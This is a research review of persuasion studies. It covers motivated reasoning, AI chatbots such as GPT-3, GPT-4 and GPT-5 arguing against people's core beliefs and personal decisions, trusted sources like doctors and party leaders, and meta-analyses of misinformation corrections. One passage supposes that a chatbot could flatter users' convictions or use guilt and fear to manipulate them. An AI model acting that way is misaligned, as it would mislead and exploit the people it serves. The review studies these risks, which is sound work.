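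Identity could still weaken an argument without making it backfire. A more relevant test is whether an argument is less persuasive when agreeing with it puts people at odds with their group. Velez and Liu cite an experiment in which Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave people arguments for a position and told some of them that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, opposed it. The arguments were about as persuasive with this information as without it. This is hard to explain on Kahan's account, because agreeing with the argument meant disagreeing with the leader. The result also fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that strong Republicans changed their views about as much as weak ones.

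#### Motivated numeracy

Kahan's account also predicted, more surprisingly, that if people use reasoning to protect their identity, those who reason best should be the most biased. Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but a hasty reader sees that 223 is the largest number and concludes that the cream works.

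Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually solved the skin cream puzzle. On the gun control version, they did much better when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, and this gap was wider than it was among people who were bad with numbers. They seemed to do the harder calculation only when the easy answer conflicted with their politics.

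This pattern has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication and did not find that people with greater numerical ability were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. People may still reason in a biased way about politics, but there is now little reason to think that clever people are more prone to this.

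### Arguing against people's own core issues

Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning replied, fairly, that the failed replications used issues that were in the news, which many participants may not have cared about. A person can follow a debate about gun control for years without any personal attachment to the issue.

Velez and Liu addressed this objection by asking participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about and write down their position. OpenAI's GPT-3 then wrote arguments about that position on the spot. Across the first three experiments, the answers covered 66 topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of them. Velez had trained at Stony Brook University, where Milton Lodge and Charles Taber developed much of the theory, and explains in *The Fairest Test* that the aim was to test it as generously as possible.

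These attitudes were strong by ordinary measures. In the second experiment, participants rated their certainty about their core issue at 96 out of 100, compared with 65 for a peripheral issue that they followed but had no strong opinion on. About three quarters had held their core position for more than four years. When asked again a week later, 81% gave exactly the same strength of agreement on the core issue, compared with 44% on the peripheral issue.

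In the first two experiments, people read short, fairly neutral arguments for their position, against it or both. They resisted the opposing arguments largely as the theory predicts. In the first experiment, about 25% of their written responses to opposing arguments were dismissive, compared with 9% of their responses to supportive ones. But their attitudes did not harden, and where anything changed, they became slightly less certain.

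The second experiment also allows a comparison between the same people's strong attitudes, on core issues, and their weak ones, on peripheral issues. When Velez and Liu asked participants to focus on the truth, those who read only opposing arguments ended up less certain than those who read only supportive ones, by 0.52 points on a nine-point scale for peripheral issues and 0.17 for core issues. Research on attitude strength would predict this difference. But when they asked participants instead to consider what the arguments meant to them given their existing beliefs, the gaps were 0.02 and 0.13, so weak attitudes no longer showed the larger gap.

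In the third experiment, participants read a full paragraph of passionate but civil disagreement written by GPT-3. They then agreed with their own core position 0.51 points less on a seven-point scale than people who had read an unrelated text. This is a substantial effect, slightly larger than the 0.40 points that Velez and Liu quote for a well-known door-to-door canvassing experiment. Politically knowledgeable people moved more than others, which counts against both motivated reasoning and the idea that knowledge makes beliefs harder to change, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048).

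#### Hostile arguments

In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told GPT-3 to attack what each participant had written. A supporter of free public universities, for example, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. Nearly everyone already scored at the top of the usual scales, so the researchers measured two other things: whether people would defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and whether they would make sacrifices to support it. A fifth experiment compared hostile and civil arguments directly.

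| Experiment and argument | Willingness to defend the position | Willingness to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, hostile | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Fifth, hostile | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| Fifth, civil | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

People can harden when somebody attacks a position they care about, but only if the attack is openly hostile, and only one of the two effects appeared both times. Their beliefs may not have become stronger, since someone who has just been insulted may want to stand up for a cause without being any more convinced that it is right. Velez and Liu suggest that people may simply answer aggression with aggression, which would not require any threat to identity.

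Most chatbots stay polite, so they would rarely provoke this reaction. The best guess from these experiments is that when a polite chatbot argues against a core belief, the belief will weaken a little.

### Topics on which opinions are strong

Another approach is to sort topics by how strongly people feel about them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated one of 30 topics with either another person or GPT-4. The topics came in three groups of ten, according to the strength of opinion. An earlier working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, explains the sorting. Twenty people rated their agreement with each topic from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged how far the ratings were from the neutral point:

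strength = average of |3 − agreement|

Keeping the penny in circulation was a low-strength topic, using animals in research was a medium-strength topic, and considering race in college admissions was a high-strength topic.

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. With those details, it raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent across all topics. On the high-strength topics alone, the increase was 64% and not statistically significant (confidence interval −15% to +216%).

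This is weak evidence that strong opinions resist AI persuasion. The 64% estimate for high-strength topics is not far below the 81% average, and its interval is so wide that the true effect could be larger than the average. In the researchers' originally planned analysis, the personalised GPT-4 had a significant effect in all three groups.

The measure isn't a good test of identity either. Distance from neutral shows how extreme an opinion is, which is a poor guide to attitude strength, and the ratings came from people other than the debaters. The researchers also assigned sides at random, so a participant arguing against her own opinion could be "persuaded" by an opponent arguing for what she already believed.

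Participants were assigned sides at random, and in every condition except the one with the personalised GPT-4, they tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. A position someone received by chance a few minutes earlier can't be part of their identity, so ten minutes of arguing for a belief can apparently be enough to harden it. The sister's years of dinner-table arguments may have hardened her beliefs in the same way.

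### Real decisions

Some of the beliefs that matter most to people are about their own lives. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a real decision they faced and turned it into a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and then OpenAI's GPT-5 argued the opposite side.

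Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 shifted people's views on personal decisions significantly more than a control conversation did (p < 0.001). It also shifted their views on ordinary debate topics. But the study can't show whether people resist persuasion more or less on personal decisions than on debate topics. It included 106 conversations about personal decisions, 32 about debate topics and only nine control conversations. The personal conversations could run to ten turns, while the others stopped at four. The researchers also collected data from some groups at different times and advise caution in comparing them.

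The control group was also a poor comparison for personal decisions. Its members chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, and rated a general debate topic before and after. Nobody rated a personal decision twice without hearing an argument about it. GPT-5 always argued against the person's first answer, so a chance drift back towards the middle would count as persuasion.

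Averages can also hide how differently people react. When Moore and colleagues traced beliefs turn by turn in 84 conversations, 44 people ended up only about 4 points closer to the AI's side, while the other 40 moved by about 44 points. The larger shifts mostly came early and then partly wore off during the conversation.

Personal relevance isn't the same as identity. A person deciding whether to leave a job has a strong interest in the outcome, which in Johnson and Eagly's terms should make good arguments more effective. She may even have chosen to discuss the decision because she wanted advice. It would be different for a nurse who thought that leaving meant abandoning her patients, or whose whole family worked at the same hospital. Yet both women could describe the decision to the chatbot in the same words and care about it equally.

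### Are deeply held beliefs more or less open to AI?

Most research on attitude strength would predict that people are less susceptible to influence on deeply held beliefs, although AI dialogues have reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much among firm believers as among others. Researchers at Google DeepMind appear to take a different view. King writes that the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, "where users might be more susceptible to influence", but this is a reason for doing a study rather than a finding.

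The two views may be about different things. Influence includes pushing people further in the direction they already lean. A chatbot that flatters a user's religious or political convictions might easily make them more extreme without contradicting the finding that strong attitudes withstand attack. Google DeepMind is also interested in manipulation, while most experiments on strong attitudes used open argument. Someone who cares deeply about a cause might dismiss a statistic but be swayed by guilt or fear, because an appeal to guilt works only on people who care.

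To support its suggestion, Google DeepMind would have to show that the same AI system, compared with no persuasion, changes people's deeply held beliefs more than their minor ones. It would also have to report results separately for people whose beliefs the AI opposed and people whose beliefs it encouraged. If susceptibility comes from emotional attachment, that attachment should increase the effect of manipulative tactics more than the effect of honest arguments.

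To establish that identity or moral conviction makes beliefs harder to change, attitude-strength researchers would have to show that people change deeply held beliefs less than minor ones they know as much about and have heard as many arguments against. Otherwise, the resistance may come from knowledge or from practice at answering objections. The researchers would also need to test more than one kind of message, since moral arguments can persuade people when practical ones fail.

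One experiment could test both predictions. Each participant would name a core belief and a peripheral one, as in Velez and Liu's second experiment, and would then talk to an AI system that argued honestly, argued manipulatively or discussed something else. But trying to manipulate people out of their core beliefs is hard to justify ethically. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by using Luttrell's method to lead a random half of the participants to see a minor opinion as a moral one, then testing whether that half becomes easier or harder to manipulate.

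## Do trusted alternative sources protect beliefs?

The man with the blood pressure tablet may have no answer to the chatbot's new analysis, but his doctor could protect his belief in two ways. She may have explained years ago why she chose that tablet, which gave him reasons to trust it before he used the chatbot. Or he may ring her the next day and hear what is wrong with the analysis.

An explanation from a trusted source before a conversation makes a person harder to persuade, but only a reply afterward can undo persuasion that has already worked. Most experiments with AI systems ask for people's opinions within minutes of the conversation, before anyone else could reply. They can therefore provide some evidence about the effect of earlier explanations, but almost none about the effect of later replies.

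### Does it matter when the doctor speaks?

In the Bayesian formula, the order doesn't affect his final rating. Suppose he rates the tablet at 80 out of 100, based on evidence worth two observations, and the chatbot's case is worth two more that point to 20. His rating falls to (2 × 80 + 2 × 20) ÷ 4, or 50.

The doctor's explanation counts as four more observations that point to 80. If he heard it before the chatbot's case, his prior rests on six observations and his rating falls only to (6 × 80 + 2 × 20) ÷ 8 = 65. If he hears it afterwards, his rating rises from 50 to (4 × 50 + 4 × 80) ÷ 8 = 65.

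Timing still matters in practice. An experimenter who questions the patient straight after the chatbot conversation would record a drop of 15 points if the doctor had already spoken to him and 30 if she hadn't. In the second case, the patient might also stop taking the tablet before he sees her. But a doctor who knows what the chatbot told him can rebut it as well as offer her own evidence. If she shows him that the new analysis doesn't exist, the chatbot's two observations no longer count and his rating goes back to 80.

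The formula also assumes that people give old evidence as much weight as new evidence. Experiments on competing messages suggest that most people don't.

### When the reply comes days later

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether the timing of competing messages changes their effect. In one experiment, people read messages that presented the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, as either a protection against terrorism or a threat to civil liberties. When people received competing messages at the same time, the messages roughly cancelled out. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people ended up closer to the one they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off.

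Suppose a message raises support for a law by 10 points, and half of that effect fades within two weeks. An equally strong message against the law would then leave support 5 points below where it started. If people had received both messages on the same day, the effects would have cancelled out.

This favours the source a person heard from most recently. A doctor who replies two weeks after the chatbot conversation has an advantage, but the effect of advice she gave at last year's check-up has probably faded. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and sees a doctor once a year will usually have heard from the chatbot last.

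Some people show the opposite pattern. Chong and Druckman found that people who processed the information deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. In *Counter-Framing Effects* (2011), they likewise report that people motivated to form a strong opinion from the first message tend to defend it against later ones. If such a person hears from a chatbot first, the doctor may find the new belief hard to change.

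In most experiments of this kind, participants read whatever the researchers give them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let people choose their own information in an experiment on health care policy that ran over several weeks. The first message then had the lasting influence, and people rejected the later one. The researchers attribute this to biased searching, in which people look for material that agrees with the opinion they have just formed. This casts doubt on the idea that other sources protect people, because someone who is free to look things up may just find more support for what the chatbot told them.

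### Party leaders as counterweights

In politics, the trusted source is often a party leader. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) ran an experiment with 48 messages on 24 policy issues, which they describe in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Voters in the experiment were no less receptive to an argument when they knew their party leader disagreed with it.

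The participants were more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden in 2020, as Rand and Tappin explain in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Each gave an opinion on five of the issues after seeing their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither. For instance, some Trump voters learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding suspected terrorists, and some read that a Senate report had found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

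The leader's position changed opinions too, often by more than the message did. Participants seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them up.

Suppose the argument against waterboarding lowers support by 4 points and Trump's endorsement raises it by 6. People who get both end up 2 points more supportive, compared with 6 if they had seen only the endorsement. The endorsement offsets the argument without making people more resistant to it, but someone who saw only their final opinions would think they had ignored the argument.

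Researchers comparing domains could easily miss this kind of protection. If they measured an AI system's effect against a control group, they would find the same effect in a domain where trusted leaders speak constantly as in one where they are silent. But outside the experiment, opinions in the first domain would stay closer to what the leaders say.

The analysis is sound. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they survived several further checks. But the design is limited because it presented the leaders' positions without reasons. A politician on television usually gives some, and a doctor can explain exactly why an argument is wrong. An argument might well have less effect when a source answers it.

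The content of a message also seems to matter more than who delivers it. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi and colleagues played people speeches for and against immigration by Presidents Obama and Trump, in recordings by either the president or an actor. The presidents influenced beliefs beyond the content of the speech only when they told their own supporters something unexpected. If the same holds for other trusted sources, when a doctor known to dislike supplements advises against another one, her opinion will add little to the reasons she gives.

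### Doctors and financial advisers

Learning what doctors in general think can change people's health decisions. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. The researchers then told the true figure to a randomly chosen part of a sample of 2,101 people. Vaccination became about four percentage points higher in that group than among the rest, and the gap was still there nine months later.

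Many people in the country were arguing about vaccines during those nine months, so the effect seems to have withstood some opposition. But nobody can reverse a vaccination, so the lasting gap shows only that the people who hadn't heard the figure didn't catch up. The experiment also didn't expose anyone to a particular attempt at persuasion and then have a doctor answer it.

Most people have a doctor they could ask. In England, general practices have more registered patients than the country has residents, because they are slow to remove people who move away. In the United States, a 2018 poll by the health research organisation KFF found that 26% of adults, and 45% of those under 30, had no primary care provider. People who have a doctor may not trust them. Perlis and colleagues (2024) found that the share of Americans with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April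 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

Far fewer people have a financial adviser. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, found in its 2022 *Financial Lives* survey that about 8% of adults had received regulated financial advice in the previous year. Others may ask a relative or read a newspaper's money pages, but few could call a professional who knows their circumstances.

Offering people an adviser doesn't solve this. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya and colleagues report that a German brokerage offered free, unbiased advice to about 8,000 customers. Only 5% accepted, and they hardly followed the advice. Similarly, only about a fifth of Akbulut and colleagues' participants asked for a health or financial adviser after talking to the AI.

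Advisers can also give bad advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors, posing as clients with different investment portfolios, to advisers in the Boston area. The advisers often encouraged clients to chase past returns, and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. If a chatbot had persuaded one of these clients to buy an index fund, an adviser might have talked the client out of it and left them worse off, so trusted sources can protect false beliefs as well as true ones.

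Almost every American has a political party to take cues from. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that only 7% leaned towards neither the Democrats nor the Republicans. But a party can offer cues only on topics where voters know its position, which may not include local issues such as a county's drainage works.

People are least likely to have someone to ask about finance, so financial beliefs should be the least protected in everyday life. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI's advantage over the cards was also largest in finance, but the shortage of financial advisers can't be the direct cause of that result. The funds were invented, so no adviser could have discussed them with participants beforehand, and participants gave their answers before they could consult one. The shortage could still matter a lot to someone moving a real pension.

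### News habits and trust in AI

People who follow many news outlets might be harder to persuade because they have already heard several sides. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this among 1,523 Americans. For each of four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, participants gave an opinion either straight away or after discussing the proposal with an AI model for three minutes. Researchers told some models to argue for one side. Other models had a measured political leaning but no instruction to argue for it.

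On average, the conversations made people 3.5 percentage points more likely to end up on the side the model favoured. The instructed models caused this effect, and those without instructions had no detectable influence.

Neither breadth of news use nor trust in AI significantly changed how far people's views moved. For news breadth, the odds ratio across all the conversations was 1.01, with a fairly narrow confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.16. A ratio of 1 means that broader news use makes no difference to persuasion. But this average includes conversations with models that persuaded nobody, where news use could not have had a protective effect.

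The instructed models provide a better test, but the estimate is much less certain. Each standard deviation of news breadth multiplied the effect by 0.89, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.15. The published results imply an overall odds ratio of about 3.3 between models arguing for opposite sides. The table shows what the interval would mean for people one standard deviation below and above average in news breadth.

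| True multiplier | Effect on people with narrow news use | Effect on people with broad news use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (low end) | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.89 (best estimate) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.15 (high end) | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Broad news use would protect beliefs considerably at the low end of the estimated range, but would make people easier to persuade at the high end. The result is evidence against the idea that people with broad news habits are almost immune to persuasion, but it can't rule out a useful degree of protection.

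The measure of news use also doesn't show whether people had a trusted source on the topic. The survey asked which media people had used in the past 24 hours, such as television or a newspaper, and which networks they had watched. Someone could have watched four networks without trusting any of them, or without hearing about the tax proposal they were about to discuss. People gave their opinion right after the conversation, so the news could have helped them resist persuasion only through what they already knew. The study doesn't test whether reading a newspaper the next morning would have changed their minds back.

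The result for trust in AI is similarly uncertain. With the instructed models, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the effect by 1.20 (interval 0.93 to 1.55). This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that trust in AI was the best predictor of how much Canadians changed their views.

People moved less when the model argued against their own party, with an odds ratio of 0.51 (0.31 to 0.83). This might mean that parties shape their supporters' opinions in advance and so make them more resistant, which would conflict with the finding that arguments work equally well against a leader's position. But Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no such difference, and their pilot study had leaned in the opposite direction, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

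### Most experiments leave people alone with the AI

Researchers have good reason to keep other sources out of an experiment, because otherwise they couldn't tell what changed a participant's mind. Aldahoul and colleagues hid a code word in their survey to catch people who pasted questions into an outside chatbot, and excluded the 45 who triggered it. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants in their policy studies from leaving the browser window. These precautions also remove any protection that comes from consulting other sources.

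Follow-up surveys partly restore it, because participants go back to their friends, newspapers and doctors in between. The effects that remain vary enormously:

- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's effect on policy opinions dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.
- In the 2025 experiments on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the AI's effect remained after a month.
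- Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who ran the GPT-4 Turbo conversations about conspiracy theories, found no sign of the effect fading after two months.
- Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, found that about half the effect of party cues remained after three days.

The losses could come from forgetting as well as from rebuttals by other sources. Nobody in these experiments tracked what participants heard between the surveys. Forgetting probably explains much of the decline Tappin and Hewitt found, because few Americans are likely to have come across a rebuttal within three days on an issue such as auditing the Federal Reserve, one of the five in their study.

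Conspiracy believers often know other believers who could persuade them again, but this didn't happen after they talked to the AI. What the AI told them may help explain why. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments had a much weaker effect on conspiracy beliefs. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Someone who has learned a specific fact can use it to answer a friend who repeats the theory, but a vague impression gives them no answer. This would be worth testing directly, by randomly choosing half of the participants to receive a reply to the AI's arguments a week later.

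A fast decline in a persuasive effect is also less reassuring when people act straight away. The AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on donations, but the charity had already received the money. A person who has moved their savings on a chatbot's advice may likewise change their mind too late to undo the decision.

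#### Letting people check for themselves

People who look for other sources don't always find good ones. Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked some people to search the internet before judging recent news articles. In the first of five experiments, this made them about 19% more likely to believe false or misleading articles. People whose searches returned low-quality sites were especially likely to be misled.

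Many people don't check a chatbot's answers against other sources. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants the chance to do so. Some who had a lot of trust in chatbots accepted the answers without checking, while others asked the same chatbot to confirm them. Even people with little trust in chatbots started from the chatbot's answer when they compared sources, because they had seen it first. Druckman and colleagues similarly found that the first message shaped how people interpreted later information.

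### When the AI is the trusted source

A growing number of people turn to chatbots for a second opinion. A chatbot could correct a claim they saw on social media, as a good doctor would. But it could also be wrong or serve someone else's interests, and its users would then have less protection than usual.

People don't seem to distrust information just because it comes from an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, some participants saw a card saying they would be talking to an AI, but their views still shifted by about 13 points, the same as without the card. When the card also said that the chatbot was designed to persuade them and explained how, the effect fell by half, to 6.3 points. The estimated effect was smaller on all 60 policy issues. Learning the chatbot's purpose lowered its credibility, but users normally have no way of knowing that purpose.

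A warning may help less with other beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them reduced the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs by only 1.8 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. However, the interval includes reductions of up to 6.1 points, more than half the effect, so the results of the two experiments may be consistent.

A chatbot that answers easy questions well can also gain trust on hard ones. *First Impressions Matter* (Agnew et al., 2018) found a similar effect with human financial advisers. People who first received good advice on a simple topic were more willing to accept poor advice from the same adviser on a topic they understood less well. Likewise, the man may trust a chatbot about his blood pressure tablet because it has correctly answered a hundred questions about recipes and spreadsheets.

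Suppose he then asks the chatbot whether it is sure. If it only repeats its case, his rating of the tablet should stay at 50. But if he counts the repetition as independent confirmation, he gives the chatbot the weight of four observations instead of two, and his rating drops to (2 × 80 + 4 × 20) ÷ 6, or 40. A second chatbot would help only if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is hard for him to judge because different chatbots are trained on much of the same text. His doctor is more likely to have information the chatbot lacks, such as how his blood pressure responded when she last changed the dose.

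## Why is misinformation harder to correct in some domains?

Telling people that a claim is false is an attempt to persuade them. Psychologists have run experiments on corrections for more than forty years, on subjects from vaccines to advertising, so this research should help identify domains that resist persuasion.

Two large reviews of research on correcting misinformation seem to disagree about health. In one, people gave up health misinformation more readily than political misinformation. In the other, health misinformation was harder to correct than misinformation about other subjects. Both results can be right, because the reviews compared health with very different things. A correction may also have little effect because the falsehood hadn't changed people's beliefs in the first place, as in some of the health experiments.

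### Two reviews of corrections

Walter and Murphy (2018) combined 65 studies in *How to unring the bell*. The average correlation (r) between receiving a correction and disbelieving the false claim was 0.27 for health, 0.18 for marketing and 0.15 for politics, where 0 means the correction had no effect.

Many other researchers report d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If the groups are equally large, r converts to d like this:

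d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

Corrections had an effect size of 0.56 for health misinformation, 0.37 for marketing and 0.30 for politics, so they worked nearly twice as well for health as for politics.

*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) combined 205 results. Corrections worked less well on health topics and on politically polarised ones. They worked better when they were detailed, when participants were likely to know the topic already and when the falsehood was fictitious. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports mixed evidence on whether health misinformation is easier to correct than political misinformation.

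### What each review compared health with

Walter and Murphy compared health with politics and marketing. Chan and Albarracín's review can't contradict Walter and Murphy on politics because it barely covers real political issues. All 12 of its political results come from three experiments on fictitious issues, such as made-up misconduct by party politicians, and Chan and Albarracín coded none of them as polarised. They left out an experiment with false news headlines about Donald Trump because it had nothing to do with science.

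Nearly half of the 205 results fall into a category called "other". In many of these experiments, participants formed an impression of an invented person, and then the experimenter told them to disregard part of what they had read. In others, they read evidence about what makes a good firefighter and later learned that it was made up.

Falsehoods invented for a study seem much easier to correct than those already in circulation. Walter and Murphy found an average r of 0.48 for the invented ones and 0.14 for the others, or about 1.09 and 0.28 in standard deviations. This gap is far larger than the one between health and politics. It makes sense because a person who read about an imaginary crime five minutes ago has no other evidence for it, no friends who believe it, and nothing to lose by dropping it.

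The difference between invented and real falsehoods could alone make health misinformation look easy to correct in one review and hard in another. Suppose a correction reduces belief in an invented falsehood by 1.1 standard deviations and belief in a real one by 0.3, whatever the domain. If half of a review's health studies use invented falsehoods and all its political studies use real ones, the average reduction is 0.7 for health and 0.3 for politics. If another review's health studies all use real falsehoods and its other studies all use invented ones, the average reduction is 0.3 for health and 1.1 for the other subjects.

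Something like this probably happened in Walter and Murphy's analysis. Their average effect across all studies was 0.35, higher than the average for health, marketing or politics alone. The studies outside those three domains must have had larger effects on average, and many experiments on corrections use invented news stories.

Chan and Albarracín adjusted statistically for whether the falsehood was fictitious, and for many other features of the experiments. But an adjustment can only separate the effects of two features if they occur in different combinations. Chan and Albarracín coded all 70 health results as being about familiar topics, compared with only 18 of the 97 "other" results. Separating the effect of health from the effect of familiarity therefore depends heavily on those 18, which come from seven experiments on topics such as misconceptions among teachers. In one version of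 the analysis, the estimated effect of health was −1.32, with a confidence interval from −2.32 to −0.33, so the true disadvantage could be modest or very large.

### The dispute over the average

Chan and Albarracín's best-known finding was that attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation "were, on average, not successful". This finding did not compare domains, and other psychologists objected that it came from how the two had combined their results.

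Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explains the objection with an invented claim that eating ants cures COVID-19. Suppose people who have read nothing about it rate the claim at 10 out of 100. After reading fake evidence they rate it at 50, and after a correction at 30. The correction effect is the drop from 50 to 30, or 20 points. The persistence of the misinformation is the gap that remains between 30 and 10, which is also 20 points. Together they make up the effect of the falsehood:

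effect of the falsehood = correction effect + persistence

Chan and Albarracín counted correction effects as positive and persistence as negative and combined them into one "debunking effect". In the ant example, +20 and −20 average to zero, even though the correction removed half of the false belief. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, then averaged the five pounds lost with the five not lost and concluded that the diet had no effect.

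Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the review. They thought it mattered because 35% of the papers they checked had cited the review as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

The authors of the review have since corrected errors in their data, which lowered the debunking effect from 0.19 to 0.11. In a response to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín give the corrected averages separately:

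| Measure | Average (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction effect | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Persistence of the misinformation | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.55 |
| Debunking effect (combined) | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

Corrections of science misinformation clearly reduce false belief, but much of it remains. If the correction effect and the remaining false belief had been measured in the same experiments, corrections would have removed a little over half of the falsehoods' effect.

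In their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín say that they never claimed corrections have no effect, and that only six of the 52 papers Butler and colleagues checked misread them this way. They combined the two measures partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both, and partly to offset publication bias. Small correction effects seem to be missing from the literature, possibly because researchers who study corrections tend not to publish failures, while those who study persistence tend not to publish cases where the misinformation faded.

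Butler and colleagues are right about the average. A debunking effect of zero means that a correction has removed about half of a falsehood's influence, and few readers would call that unsuccessful. But publication bias could inflate the 0.39 estimate, as Chan and Albarracín point out. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced the original result from the same data and found that it became statistically significant with some other statistical methods.

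### Do the findings about domains survive?

Chan and Albarracín point out that they were mainly interested in what makes corrections work better or worse, but combining measures of correction and persistence can distort those findings too. If researchers in one domain mostly measure correction and those in another mostly measure persistence, the second domain will look harder to correct even if people respond identically in both.

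The mix differs a great deal. The table counts the 205 results that Chan and Albarracín first published and gives the median of the correction effects only.

| Domain | Correction results | Persistence results | Median correction effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 51 | 19 | 0.2 |
| Environment | 26 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Politics | 12 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Other | 36 | 61 | 1.1 |

These medians are a rough guide. They don't account for the size or quality of the experiments, and the corrected version of the review has different effect sizes and 245 results. The original data also contain some strange entries, such as a result about the HPV vaccine that is listed under environment with an implausible effect of 10 standard deviations. Such errors affect medians much less than averages.

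The finding that health misinformation is harder to correct survives the criticism, but the difficulty isn't specific to health. Combining the measures should have made the "other" category look hard to correct, since most of its results count as negative, yet health still came out worse. Correction effects alone show the same gap, with a median of 0.2 for health and 1.1 for "other". However, the median for the environment is also 0.2. Most of the environmental results are about climate change and genetically modified food, so health misinformation is about as hard to correct as misinformation on other public controversies, while the easy cases are laboratory stories about fictional people.

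Chan and Albarracín found that corrections worked better on familiar topics, but this apparent advantage may come entirely from combining two measures. About 63% of the results on unfamiliar topics measure persistence, compared with 20% of those on familiar topics, so unfamiliar topics would look harder to correct even if familiarity had no effect. Within the "other" category, the median correction effect is 1.0 for familiar topics and 1.1 for unfamiliar ones. If the advantage were real, it would count against the Bayesian idea that people with more evidence move less.

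The finding about polarisation looks more reliable because it also appears within health. The median correction effect is 0.1 for polarised health topics, mostly vaccines and COVID-19, and 0.4 for unpolarised ones, nearly all of which are about tobacco, nicotine or e-cigarettes. The finding also fits Walter and Murphy's low figure for politics. However, only eight correction effects are about unpolarised health topics, and the gap could come as much from people's familiarity with the arguments about vaccines as from identity.

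Health seems too broad to be a useful domain. Smoking and vaccination are both health topics, but the difference between them in how hard misinformation is to correct may be as large as the one Walter and Murphy found between health and politics.

### Falsehoods that convince nobody

A correction can fail because people won't give up a false belief, or because they never held it. A correction that only restores people's earlier view can lower belief by no more than the false message raised it. If the message raised belief by 40 points, the correction can remove up to 40, but if the message had no effect, the correction won't have one either.

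Chan and Albarracín's data include a 1990 experiment by Golding and colleagues in which false information shifted people's judgments by 1.91 standard deviations. When the experimenters retracted it as a mistake, judgments moved back by 1.79, leaving a shift of 0.12. The data also include a 2021 experiment by Kuru and colleagues on misinformation meant to make people hesitate about vaccines. The false message shifted beliefs by only −0.02, and the two corrections had effects of 0.13 and 0.08. Because the false message left essentially nothing to correct, a reader who saw only the correction effects might wrongly think people were far more stubborn about vaccines.

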